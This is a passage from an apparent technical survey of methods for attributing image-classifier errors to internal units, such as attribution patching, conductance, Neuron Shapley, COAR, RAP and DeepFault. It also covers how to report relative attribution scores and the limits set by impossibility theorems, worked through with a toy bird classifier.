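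The correction has no effect in many image classifiers. Zhang and Wang assume that the network is smooth, which is true with the activation functions common in language models. But a ResNet with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, and so is its margin. The second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, so the correction is zero and every unit gets a perfect reliability score of 0. In the leaf-detector example, the score would be 0 even though the estimate is 3 and the true effect is 2. Taking several steps still helps, because the gradient can change between steps.

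Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) makes real swaps for a sample of units and adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. The remaining swaps go to the units with the largest estimates. With 256 real swaps per layer in a 9-billion-parameter language model, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the swaps on the largest estimates. But adding the same number to every unchecked estimate leaves those units in the same order, so the correction improves the scores' accuracy more than it helps find overlooked units.

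Results vary a lot between networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* used attribution patching on every neuron in the feed-forward layers of six large language models, then swapped the activations of the top 0.1% for each task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same broad kind, such as two sorts of formal reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. The estimates had therefore identified groups of neurons that mattered, though this doesn't test the score of any one neuron. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.089) between estimated and real effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of change to the input, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the real effect was negative. No single cause of these errors is obvious. Researchers had suspected layer normalisation, a rescaling step,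 but the estimates hardly improved when *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it.

### Following the whole path

If the gradient at one end of a change is misleading, one can add up gradients along the way. Integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels, does this by turning a reference picture gradually into the real one. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extended it to units inside the network and called the result conductance. With x′ as the reference picture, x as the real one, F as the output and y as the unit's activation, its conductance is

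Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where i runs over pixels and α goes from 0 at the reference picture to 1 at the real one. The product inside the integral is the part of each pixel's influence that passes through the unit.

The formula looks expensive because of the sum over pixels, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 pictures for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum isn't needed. By the chain rule, the pixel terms add up to the rate at which y itself changes along the path, so the conductance is approximately

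Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k−1).

This method does attribution patching in small steps, with a forward and a backward pass for each. For the leaf detector, the steps up to a foliage reading of 2 count in full and the steps from 2 to 3 add nothing, so the score is 2, which is correct.

The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the total change in the output as all the units move together. Along the path from the lake picture to the forest picture, the margin rises by 3.0, of which conductance assigns 2.7 to u1. Single-unit effects needn't add up to the total, because a swap measures what one unit does while the others stay fixed. Suppose the output is the product of two units that both go from 0 to 1. Conductance assigns 0.5 to each, but switching off either one in the final picture removes the whole output.

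Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that simpler scores can be seriously wrong. A unit's activation is never negative after a ReLU, so the activation alone doesn't show whether the unit supports or opposes a class. "Internal influence" averages the gradient along the path but ignores the direction in which the unit's activation changed. If a unit goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals its activation, the unit has lowered the output by 1, but its internal influence is +1.

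Gradient times activation fails when the gradient at a unit's actual activation, y, isn't typical of the path from zero to y. If the output is max(0, y − 1) and y is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the score is 1.1. (The paper sets y just below 1, where the gradient is zero, but its point holds just above 1.) The sign can also be wrong. If the output starts at 0, falls at a rate of 1 until y reaches 1, and then rises at the same rate, the output at y = 1.1 is −0.9, but the score is +1.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues also report wrong signs in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

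Their experiments on photographs are less one-sided. For 100 ImageNet pictures and a network with 5,484 filters, they switched off each method's ten highest-scoring filters per picture, one at a time, and correlated the scores with the drop in the top class's logit. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They regard the 0.92 as an artefact, because switching off one filter is close to measuring a gradient. But someone who wants an estimate of single-unit effects that takes little compute can still rely on that figure. Gradient times activation is what attribution patching would give with zero as the replacement value.

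Conductance did better than internal influence at finding filters that change the label together. Switching off its top filters one after another changed the prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. Switching off the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction in only five pictures. These tests used the logit of the class the network predicted. On a misclassified picture that is the wrong class, so the scores would again attribute the error to a unit like u4.

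Taking many steps doesn't always make the scores more accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, with an all-black image as the reference. They set a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their reference values at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for a single gradient times the difference in activation. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. The single gradient took 14 seconds and conductance took 564. The researchers warn against generalising from this network, since a single gradient fails wherever a function is flat.

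They also tested DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from the reference back through the layers by fixed rules instead of following a path. It was almost as fast as the single gradient and had the lowest errors, 422.2 and 145.7. However, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function with different internal steps.

### Averaging over partly disabled networks

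All the methods so far score a unit while the rest of the network works normally. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) instead averages a filter's effect over versions of the network in which other filters are missing, giving equal weight to each possible number of missing filters. This score is the Shapley value, the average over all orders of switching units on, which DeepSensor also used. *Neuron Shapley* applies it to V, a measure of the network's performance such as accuracy, instead of the change in loss. The method removes a filter by replacing its output with its average over a set of validation pictures, without retraining the network.

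A unit's Shapley value can differ from the effect of ablating that unit alone. Let V be 1 if the landbird over the lake gets the right label and 0 otherwise, with zero as the replacement value and a tie counted as wrong. The label is right only when the perching-shape unit u3 is on and u1 is off. Switching off u3 in the intact network changes nothing, since the label is already wrong. But u3 has a Shapley value of +0.5, because the calculation also includes partly ablated networks, and in half of all orders of switching units on, u3 comes before u1 and makes the label right. The score for u1 is −0.5, and the other two units score 0.

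With 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier they studied, going through every set is impossible. Ghorbani and Zou sample instead:

1. Put the filters in a random order.
2. Remove them one after another and record how much performance drops each time.
3. Stop once performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining filters' effects in this order as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders, and keep a running average and a confidence interval for each filter.
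5. Stop sampling a filter once its interval lies clearly above or below the score of the 100th-ranked filter.

The last step treats the task as a "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler deciding which slot machines are worth more tries. It accepts less precise scores for filters that are clearly in or out of the top 100. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and stopping each order early reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten. The method still takes a lot of computation. Even 1,000 samples per filter in that network would mean about 3 million evaluations, each on a batch of pictures.

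The scores were concentrated in very few filters. Removing the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, it took about twice as many to lower accuracy by the same amount. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy to 8% with Shapley scores and to 40% with conductance. The comparison favours the Shapley scores because Ghorbani and Zou judged both methods by the drop in accuracy after removing filters, which is also what they calculated the Shapley scores from, whereas conductance explains the output on individual pictures.

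More of the top 100 filters were in early layers, where they respond to things like stripes or the difference between black and white. A network can't recognise much of anything without them, but that doesn't make them responsible for any particular mistake. To find filters that cause errors, one has to choose a V that measures those errors and look at the most negative scores. Ghorbani and Zou did this with a network that classified faces by gender, using its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race as V. Switching off the filters with the most negative scores raised the network's accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

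### Fitting a model to random ablations

COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", is the method of Shah and colleagues. It switches off random groups of units, records the margin each time, and looks for one score per unit such that the scores add up to the right margin. For a single picture, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset containing a fixed share of the units, and set their weights to zero.
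2. Run the picture through the network and record the margin.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression, which finds the scores w and the constant b that minimise the squared error in

margin ≈ b + (sum of w over the units left on).

A score of +2 means the model predicts that switching the unit off will lower the correct class's margin by 2 points. A unit that pushes towards the wrong label should have a negative score. Shah and colleagues ran this method on three networks.

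| Network | Pictures | Units scored | Units off in each sample | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 |

One can score a filter while more than a thousand others are off, because the subsets are random. In the ResNet-50 experiment, any given filter is off in about 5,000 of the 100,000 samples, and the other missing filters are much the same mixture in those samples as in the remaining 95,000. The difference in average margin between the two groups therefore mostly reflects the filter itself. The regression essentially makes this comparison for all filters at once.

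A COAR score is close to the average effect of turning off a filter when a random 5% of the others are also off. This makes it intermediate between the single-unit effect and the Shapley value.

| Score | State of the other units | Cost for 22,720 filters on one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit effect | All on | 22,721 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | All on, with the effect estimated from a gradient | Two forward passes and one backward |
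| Conductance | All moving together from the reference picture | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| COAR | A random 5% off | 100,000 forward passes |
| Neuron Shapley | Any number off, each number equally likely | Up to 22,720 forward passes for each random order |

If the units' effects add up, as they do for our four bird units, the ablation scores all agree. Real networks aren't additive, so the scores depend on how much of the network is switched off. Shah and colleagues chose 5% and 10% so that the ablated networks would still behave somewhat like the originals. Switching off 15% of the units lowered accuracy substantially in the ResNets, but not in the vision transformer.

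To test the scores, they drew new random subsets, used the regression to predict the margin after each ablation, and correlated the predictions with the real margins. On ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. The next best method, adding up single-unit effects, averaged 0.34. COAR therefore explains about 42% of the variance in the margin across ablations, compared with about 12% for single-unit effects. Conductance and internal influence did poorly on all three networks.

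COAR can also work with fewer samples. On ResNet-50 it still beat single-unit effects with a fifth of the data. That took 20,000 passes, slightly fewer than the 22,720 needed to switch off every filter once. With fewer samples than filters, many sets of scores fit the data equally well, so the result depends on how the regression software chooses among them. On CIFAR-10 COAR beat single-unit effects with a tenth of the data, but that is 5,000 passes, still more than twice the number of filters.

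### Whether the test favours COAR

The test is fair in one respect, because it uses subsets that the regression was not fitted to. With 22,720 free scores, the regression could easily have fit chance patterns in its own samples, so predicting unseen ablations shows that it learned something more general.

The test does favour COAR when used to compare methods, though. COAR's regression was fitted to networks with a random 5% of filters off, and the test uses the same kind of network. Single-unit effects are measured with one filter off, so they need not predict what happens when 1,136 are off at once. Shah and colleagues' own results show that this match matters. Scores fitted with 5% of filters off predicted small ablations better than scores fitted with 10% off, but predicted large ones worse.

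COAR's advantage extends somewhat beyond the training conditions. On CIFAR-10, its correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of missing filters rose from 10% to 15%, and it stayed ahead of the other methods at every share plotted. But it can't beat the single-unit effect when only one filter is missing, because that effect is then the true answer by definition.

Which score is better therefore depends on the goal. Ablating or swapping this water filter directly tests whether it alone made the network call a landbird a "waterbird", while a COAR score is an indirect estimate from damaged networks. COAR's scores are more relevant for choosing a group of filters to remove together, and the researchers used them to correct errors this way. Even then, the group would consist of filters with extreme scores, whereas the test used random ones.

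The averages also cover both correct and incorrect predictions. An investigator interested in particular failures can repeat the test on those pictures, with ablations of the size they intend to use.

A further limitation comes from the sampling, and the correlation test can't reveal it. As Shah and colleagues define the method, every sample switches off exactly the same number of units. One can then add any constant to all the scores, adjust b to match, and get the same predictions. Suppose we always switch off exactly one of the four bird units. Both of these solutions fit all four margins perfectly:

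| Solution | u1 (water) | u2 (long bill) | u3 (perching shape) | u4 (any bird) | b | Predicted margin with all units on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| All scores raised by 1 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

In the second solution, the long bill appears to support "landbird", although it does the opposite. Both solutions give the correct ranking and gaps between units, but the zero point is arbitrary. The regression software sets it, for instance by preferring small scores. With 22,720 filters, the shift is probably small compared with the largest scores, but it could reverse the sign of many small ones. Including the intact network and some ablations of other sizes among the samples would determine the zero point. In the example, one run with all four units on is enough to rule out the second solution.

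### Beyond adding up

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of fixed scores is the wrong form for a network whose units interact. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that COAR leaves out the relationships between components. Adding a term for every pair of filters is impractical because 22,720 filters make about 258 million pairs, far too many to estimate from 100,000 samples.

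A nonlinear model can account for interactions without listing them, and recent work on related problems suggests that this can help. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training task or example contributes to a model's performance, also by fitting a model to results on random subsets. Its nonlinear model predicted unseen results better than a linear one, by over 42% on average for modular arithmetic and 25% for a coin-flip task. Filters may not interact as strongly as training tasks do.

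Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, start from COAR's additive assumption and replace its regression with a small neural network. They studied classifiers that identify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. For each jet, they made 50,000 slightly altered copies, trained the network to predict how the classifier's output would change, and used it to calculate how strongly each pair or triplet of particles interacts.

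For the median jet, the small network accounted for about 99% of the variance in the deepest version of one type of classifier and 85% to 88% in the deepest version of another. These figures aren't comparable with COAR's 42%, because Laatu and colleagues made small changes to at most 32 particles in the input, while COAR switches off more than a thousand filters completely. Since they altered inputs and not units, their interaction scores show which particles the classifier combines, but not which part of the network combines them.

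## What relative attribution scores can and cannot show

A swap that raises the landbird's margin by 2.7 is easy to interpret, because the score is in the same units as the margin, which was short by 1.5. Researchers often convert such a score into a percentage, a rank or a distance from a reference value. This makes scores easier to compare, but each score then depends on both the unit's effect and what it is compared with. A percentage can be high because the unit had a large effect or because the total was small, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

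### What a score can be relative to

Some attribution scores give each unit's share of a logit. For the landbird over the lake, the any-bird unit u4 supplies 53% of the "waterbird" logit, the water-texture unit u1 supplies 40%, and the long-bill unit u2 supplies 7%. Removing u1 corrects the label, but removing u4 leaves the margin unchanged even though its share is larger.

Dividing each contribution by the margin avoids this mistake but creates another problem. The margin of −1.5 is the sum of −3.0 from u1, −0.5 from u2 and +2.0 from the perching-shape unit u3, so the shares are 200%, 33% and −133%. They add up to 100%, but it is hard to say what 200% of an error means. If u3 rose from 1.0 to 1.7, the margin would be −0.1 and u1's share would be 3,000%, even though u1's contribution would be unchanged.

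Statisticians face the same problem when a treatment works through two routes with opposing effects. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (2026) gives the example of ATLAS, a steroid-prevention programme with a direct effect of −0.181 and an indirect effect of +0.042, for a total of −0.139. Dividing the indirect effect by the total gives −30%, which is not meaningful as a share. The paper instead divides by the sum of the two effects' absolute values, 0.223. The indirect route then accounts for 19% of this combined size, and 38% of the combined size cancels out.

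For the landbird, the absolute values of the contributions sum to 5.5. Of this total, u1 accounts for 55%, u3 for 36% and u2 for 9%, and 73% cancels out when the signs are included. These shares can't exceed 100%, but they don't show the sign of each contribution. A reader who saw only the percentages might blame u3 for about a third of the error, although u3 is the only unit that reduces it.

A second family of scores divides a unit's effect by the total effect of changing the input. Researchers who swap activations usually call this fraction "percentage recovery". The experiments on when a cue becomes "locked in" calculated it from the predicted class's logit instead of the margin.

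The forest background raises the landbird's margin by 3.0, and swapping u1 alone raises it by 2.7, so u1's recovery is 90%. In a second picture, changing the background raises the margin by only 0.05 and a swap raises it by 0.04, so the recovery is 80%. In a third, changing the background raises the margin by 5.0 and a swap raises it by 2.0, so the recovery is 40%. The swap in the third picture scores half as high as the one in the second, although it raises the margin by fifty times as much.

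Noise also distorts relative scores more when the total is small. If rerunning the network can shift the measured effect of a swap by 0.03 in either direction, the 80% could have come out anywhere from 20% to 140%, while the 40% could only have ranged from 39.4% to 40.6%.

Ranks discard the size of the scores. Suppose we replace the lake with a nearly identical one, so that u1 falls by 0.02 and the other units don't change. Swapping u1 raises the margin by 0.03. This ranks u1 first, as it did with the forest, even though no swap between these two pictures could correct the label. Similarly, a list of the ten most responsible filters contains ten filters for any picture, even one the classifier labels correctly.

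The last family of methods, which includes attribution patching and conductance, measures a unit's activation relative to a reference value. A unit at its reference value scores zero, however much it contributes. u1's score for the margin is −3.0 with zero as the reference and −2.7 with the forest picture as the reference. If the reference is another lake picture on which u1 is also at 2.0, the score is 0. If the reference is 2.2, u1's average over pictures with water, the score is +0.3, so the unit that causes the error appears to help the correct class. That score correctly reflects that this picture has slightly less water texture than most pictures with water, but it doesn't help find the cause of the error.

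### Relative Attributing Propagation

Some methods make the comparison inside the calculation, where it is harder to see. One example is RAP, which Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) developed in *Relative Attributing Propagation* to improve on layer-wise relevance propagation. The older method starts from the predicted class's logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total, known as the relevance, stays the same throughout.

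Nam and colleagues objected that a very active neuron can get a relevance score near zero even when it plays a major role. Such a neuron typically raises the activity of some neurons in the next layer and lowers that of others, so it collects a large positive and a large negative relevance, which cancel. In the heatmaps, positive and negative spots appear side by side on the same object. The researchers wanted a neuron with a major role to get a high score whatever the direction of its effect.

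Their method has three steps:

1. In the layer that feeds the logits, calculate each neuron's contribution to the predicted class, including a portion of the constant. Drop the minus signs, then rescale the values so that their total is unchanged.
2. Move down one layer. Divide each upper neuron's relevance among the lower neurons that raised its sum, in proportion to how much each one raised it. Then give an extra amount to the lower neurons that reduced its sum. This extra amount is the upper neuron's relevance multiplied by the negative contributions' share of all contributions, ignoring signs.
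3. The lower layer now has too much relevance. Divide the excess by the number of active neurons in that layer and subtract the result from every one of them.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat down to the picture, where a standard rule for pixels applies. Step 3, the uniform shift, can reverse the apparent meaning of a score. Suppose an upper neuron has a relevance of 6.0, and three active neurons below it contribute +5.5, +0.5 and −4.0. The extra amount is 6.0 × 4.0/10.0 = 2.4, so the shift is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

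| Lower neuron | Contribution | Relevance after step 2 | Relevance after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | +5.5 | 5.5 | +4.7 |
| n2 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| n3 | −4.0 | 2.4 | +1.6 |

The scores add up to 6.0 again, as they should. But n2, which supports the upper neuron, has a negative score, and n3, which opposes it, has a positive one. A minus sign in RAP can therefore mean "below average" instead of "opposes the class". Nam and colleagues write that their criterion is "the amount of each contribution, not the direction".

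The RAP experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures. One test measured how much relevance fell on the wrong side of a box around the object, so lower scores are better. RAP scored 0.252 on VGG-16 and 0.164 on ResNet-50, where the next best scores were 0.616 and 0.302. When the researchers turned RAP's VGG-16 heatmaps into outlines of the object, the average overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 62.2%, compared with 58.1% for the best earlier attribution method. Some systems trained specifically to outline objects did no better than RAP.

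In a further test, they blacked out the pixels with the most negative relevance, 100 at a time, up to 4,000 pixels. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other methods that produce negative scores. This fits the "below average" reading, because removing pixels that opposed the predicted class should have made the network more confident, whereas removing pixels that matter little can have little effect.

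These results are good evidence that RAP separates the object from its surroundings in pictures that the network classifies correctly, but this is the wrong test for errors. In the landbird picture, the water causes the error, and a method that reliably placed relevance on the bird would miss it. RAP also starts from the predicted class, which is wrong for a misclassified picture, so the highest-scoring neurons could include some that strongly opposed the wrong label. Switching off the top-scoring neurons would then remove part of the network's evidence for the right answer. RAP can help to shortlist neurons with a large role, but finding out whether each one supported or opposed the predicted class requires the original signed contributions or an ablation.

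### DeepFault and suspicious neurons

Software engineers have long ranked lines of code by how often each line runs when a program fails its tests. In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied this idea to neurons. They ran a network on a test set and counted how often each neuron's activation was above a threshold when the network was wrong and when it was right. They then used three formulas from software testing to turn these counts into a "suspiciousness" score.

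Let F and S be the numbers of failures and successes, and let f and s be the numbers of each in which the neuron was active. The table shows the formulas and compares two neurons on a test set with 10 failures and 990 successes. Neuron A was active in one failure and no successes, and neuron B in nine failures and 50 successes.

| Measure | Formula | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | (f/F) / (f/F + s/S) | 1.0 | 0.95 |
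| Ochiai | f / √(F × (f + s)) | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| D* | f³ / (s + F − f) | 0.11 | 14.3 |

Tarantula ranks A first, with the highest possible score, based on a single picture. It compares a neuron's failure rate with its success rate, so any failure rate above zero gets the highest score when the success rate is zero. Ochiai ranks B first because it also counts how many of the failures a neuron covers. D* also ranks B first, by a far wider margin, because it cubes the number of failures. The exponent is adjustable, and Eniser and colleagues used 3. Which neuron is more suspicious therefore depends on whether missed failures or false alarms matter more.

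All three scores measure correlation, as Eniser and colleagues note. In the earlier bird data, the error rate was 5% both for pictures with water and for pictures without it. If u1 counts as active only over water, its Tarantula score is 0.5, the same as an unrelated neuron's. DeepFault analyses each class separately, which solves this problem. Among landbirds, u1 is active in every failure and in no success, so its Tarantula and Ochiai scores are both 1.0. But the ripple detector also scores 1.0 on both, even though it cannot change a label.

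To test the scores, the researchers slightly altered correctly classified pictures to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons in each of six networks, three that classify handwritten digits and three trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons from a similar mix of layers.

Targeting ten neurons in each digit network lowered accuracy on the altered pictures to between 13% and 40%, compared with 75% to 87% for random neurons. On CIFAR-10, targeting the ten neurons that Tarantula ranked highest lowered accuracy to between 20% and 62%, compared with 79% to 91% for random ones. D* did no better than random selection on CIFAR-10, leaving accuracy at 90% or above, perhaps because it mostly chose neurons in early layers.

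Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons' weights are insufficiently trained. The random baseline makes it likely that the scores reflect something real, at least with Tarantula. However, the experiment changed the pictures rather than the neurons directly. An edit that raises a suspicious neuron's activation can affect every other neuron too, and the researchers noticed that it often raised the activations of the next most suspicious ones. The altered pictures might simply have come to resemble the kind the network gets wrong. Ablating the same neurons on the natural failures would have tested whether they caused those failures.

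Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise DeepFault for using an arbitrary activation threshold and scoring neurons one by one. They instead score whole paths through the network, using layer-wise relevance propagation to pick the neurons on each path. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. Much of the gain seems to come from how they alter the images, which increases the activations of the neurons on a path one after another. With ordinary gradient ascent, which increases them together, the path method reached only 60.61%. They also point out that a misclassification doesn't necessarily mean the network has a bug, since no classifier is always right.

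### Why researchers use relative scores

The margin is a relative quantity, and it is useful because it cancels evidence that both classes share, such as the evidence from u4. Differences like this are measured in logits, so they have no denominator that could come close to zero.

A neuron's relative attribution score depends on which two classes are compared. Suppose the classifier had a third class, "boat", to which u1 also had a weight of 1.5. In a contrast between "waterbird" and "boat", u1 would score 0 because it supports both equally. In the contrast between "waterbird" and "landbird", it would still contribute 3.0 points towards the error. Both scores are correct, but only the second explains why the classifier labelled the landbird a waterbird.

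Dividing is also useful because it removes differences in the scale of the logits. Doubling every weight and constant in the final layer of the bird classifier doubles every logit. The network still gives every picture the same label, but swapping u1 now raises the margin by 5.4 instead of 2.7. Someone comparing the two versions in logits would conclude that u1 matters twice as much in the second, whereas percentage recovery is 90% in both. Networks trained separately, or different layers and pictures in one network, can differ in scale for equally uninteresting reasons.

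*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how language models pick the largest of several numbers, divides the effect of each swap by the difference in output between the clean and corrupted runs. It reports that this difference averages 10 to 13 logits, so the denominator is generally large, and a reader can convert a ratio of 0.1 back to roughly one logit. The paper also warns that the ratio can fall below 0 or above 1, and that in some cases it measures how far the output moved without the answer changing.

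### Reporting the denominator, or withholding the ratio

Reporting the denominator helps even when it is far from zero, because there may be several reasonable choices. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured how far the combined effect of two GPT-2-small components on the output departs from the sum of their separate effects. In the median run, the departure averaged 0.00709 logits, which was 0.427% of the full range of the second component's effects across all the settings they tried, but 2.62% of its typical effect. The range is larger than the typical effect because it includes settings beyond the component's normal values.

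Averaging also affects the result. In the median run, the largest single departure was 17.4% of the typical effect. The same experiment can therefore be correctly reported as showing 0.4%, 3% or 17%, and a writer could choose the figure that makes the interaction look small or large. For a follow-up, the researchers set a limit of 1% of the range. At the first experiment's ratio between the two scales, that is about 6.5% of the typical effect, so the limit was looser than it sounds.

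Kadu and colleagues also declined to draw a conclusion from a large ratio. In the follow-up, the median departure was 0.012 logits for the components under study and 0.000233 for control components, roughly a 50-fold difference. They had measured numerical noise by repeating the calculations in a different order and with different batch sizes. Only 111 of the 268 control runs exceeded that noise by their chosen factor of ten, so they left the comparison unresolved.

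Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applies this caution through a rule called the "ratio gate". The rule is to resample the data many times, keeping each numerator with its denominator, and to check the denominator's interval before calculating anything else. The ratio is reported only if that interval excludes zero, and it is accompanied by its own interval and the denominator.

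The study examined language models that start to behave badly in general after training on bad advice in one field. An intervention lowered the rate of bad answers from 27.7% to zero. The interval for the starting rate was 21.3% to 34.6%, so the rate was high enough for "a 100% reduction" to be meaningful. A fall from 1% to zero would also be a 100% reduction, but might reflect only a handful of answers.

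For a set of misclassified pictures, the gate would apply to the average total effect of the counterfactual change. If changing the background raises the margin by 0.05 on average, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.12, no unit's recovery should be reported. Even when the average passes, pictures with tiny total effects can distort an average of percentages. If the swaps recover 0.04 of a total effect of 0.05 on one picture (80%) and 2.00 of 5.00 on another (40%), the percentages average 60%. Dividing the summed recovered effects by the summed total effects gives 2.04 out of 5.05, or 40%, which better describes how much of the background's effect the swaps reproduced.

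Leaving out pictures with small totals is another option, but the cut-off can determine the result. *SPACE* (2026), which develops a memory system for streaming video, measures recovery from corrupted memories relative to the initial damage and compares its system with a rival at several cut-offs. With half the memory corrupted, its system led at every cut-off, by between 0.0145 and 0.0322. With a quarter corrupted, the initial damage was smaller and which system led depended on the cut-off, so the paper does not claim a robust improvement there.

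Opposing effects can push a relative score above 100% even when its denominator is well away from zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which studies AI systems that act in several steps, constructs a case where a step has a total effect of +0.30, made up of a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 that passes through later steps. The later steps' share is therefore 133%. Capping it at 100% would make the step look the same as one whose whole effect passes through later steps. The paper instead leaves the share undefined whenever the direct and total effects have opposite signs or the direct effect is larger than the total, and reports how many cases it excluded.

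Steps with almost no total effect are also excluded. Earlier code gave them a share of zero, as though their influence were entirely direct, when they had almost no influence. In a run on artificial data, excluding 80 such steps out of 240 raised a rank correlation from 0.698 to 0.855. Because exclusions can change the result this much, it is worth printing the number of excluded steps next to it.

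Sometimes the simplest solution is to report the raw effect rather than divide it by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) includes a control with a scrambled trigger, which made those outputs nearly identical. Percentages would have swung wildly because the divisor was close to zero, so the researchers plotted the control in logits. The line was flat, as expected when there is no effect to recover.

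### Rank recovery

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied language models that judge whether two passages have the same author. In each test, they ran a model on a passage by a different author and replaced one layer's activations with those from a passage by the same author. They used a count instead of percentage recovery, which worked badly because some of their models produce scores so close together that the ratio's denominator is nearly zero.

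Rank recovery is the proportion of cases, among those the intact model ranks correctly, in which the model ranks the same-author passage above the other after the swap. Chance is 0.5. Rank recovery let the researchers compare models whose scores are on very different scales. It first passed 0.75 at layer 10 in a model that averages over all the words of a passage, and at layers 15 and 16 in two models that compare smaller pieces of text.

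For an image classifier, the equivalent is the proportion of misclassified pictures for which the correct class ranks first after a swap. This measure is as coarse as accuracy because it ignores any change in the margin that doesn't correct the label. When Kulumba and colleagues examined models early in training, they went back to percentage recovery, extreme values included, because rank recovery was too coarse to show a signal that was emerging gradually.

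They also reported the average absolute change in score, which was about ten times smaller in the averaging model than in the other two. Rank recovery had not shown this difference. For the same reason, someone studying a classifier's errors can report the change in the margin alongside the proportion of corrected labels.

Even a well-reported ratio can omit the direction of an effect. Nadaf proposes that a headline statistic should be able to show the result that would most change the reader's mind. In a study of errors, a share calculated from absolute effect sizes can't do this, because it doesn't distinguish a unit that caused the mistake from one that nearly prevented it.

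### What the impossibility theorems imply for units

The problems so far come from converting an effect into a relative score, but in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) identify a limit that also applies to scores in the output's own units. They consider methods that score a model's inputs and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its reference value, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

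Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, are both complete and linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that, for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behavior from its scores. For example, a positive score for a feature does not reliably indicate that a small increase in that feature would raise the output. The researchers also found results close to random guessing in tests on image data.

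For example, suppose a single unit has a reference activation of 0 and an actual activation of 2. In one network, the output rises steadily from 0 to 3 as the activation goes from 0 to 2. In another, the output rises from 0 to 5 when the activation reaches 1.5, then falls back to 3. Completeness requires a score of +3 in both cases. But raising the activation slightly above 2 increases the output in the first network and, if the fall continues, lowers it in the second. In a third network, the output rises from 0 to 2 and returns to 0, so the score is zero even though the unit affects the output.

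Bilodeau and colleagues proved their theorem for input features, but one can apply it to internal units by treating a layer's activations as the inputs and the later layers as the model. Neuron Shapley and conductance are both complete and linear in this sense, so the theorem's warning probably applies to them too, although conductance follows the activations along their own path through the network. The theorem doesn't cover RAP, because dropping the minus signs breaks linearity, but RAP's signs are unreliable anyway.

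The theorem limits what one can safely infer from the scores alone, but some scores are still useful. If the later layers are very simple, the network's behavior can't differ much from what one would predict from the scores. The four bird units feed straight into the logits, so their contributions give the exact effect of any change to them. For a filter deep inside a ResNet-50, a large positive score doesn't guarantee that turning the filter down will lower the output, and the filter may still affect the output even if its score is zero.

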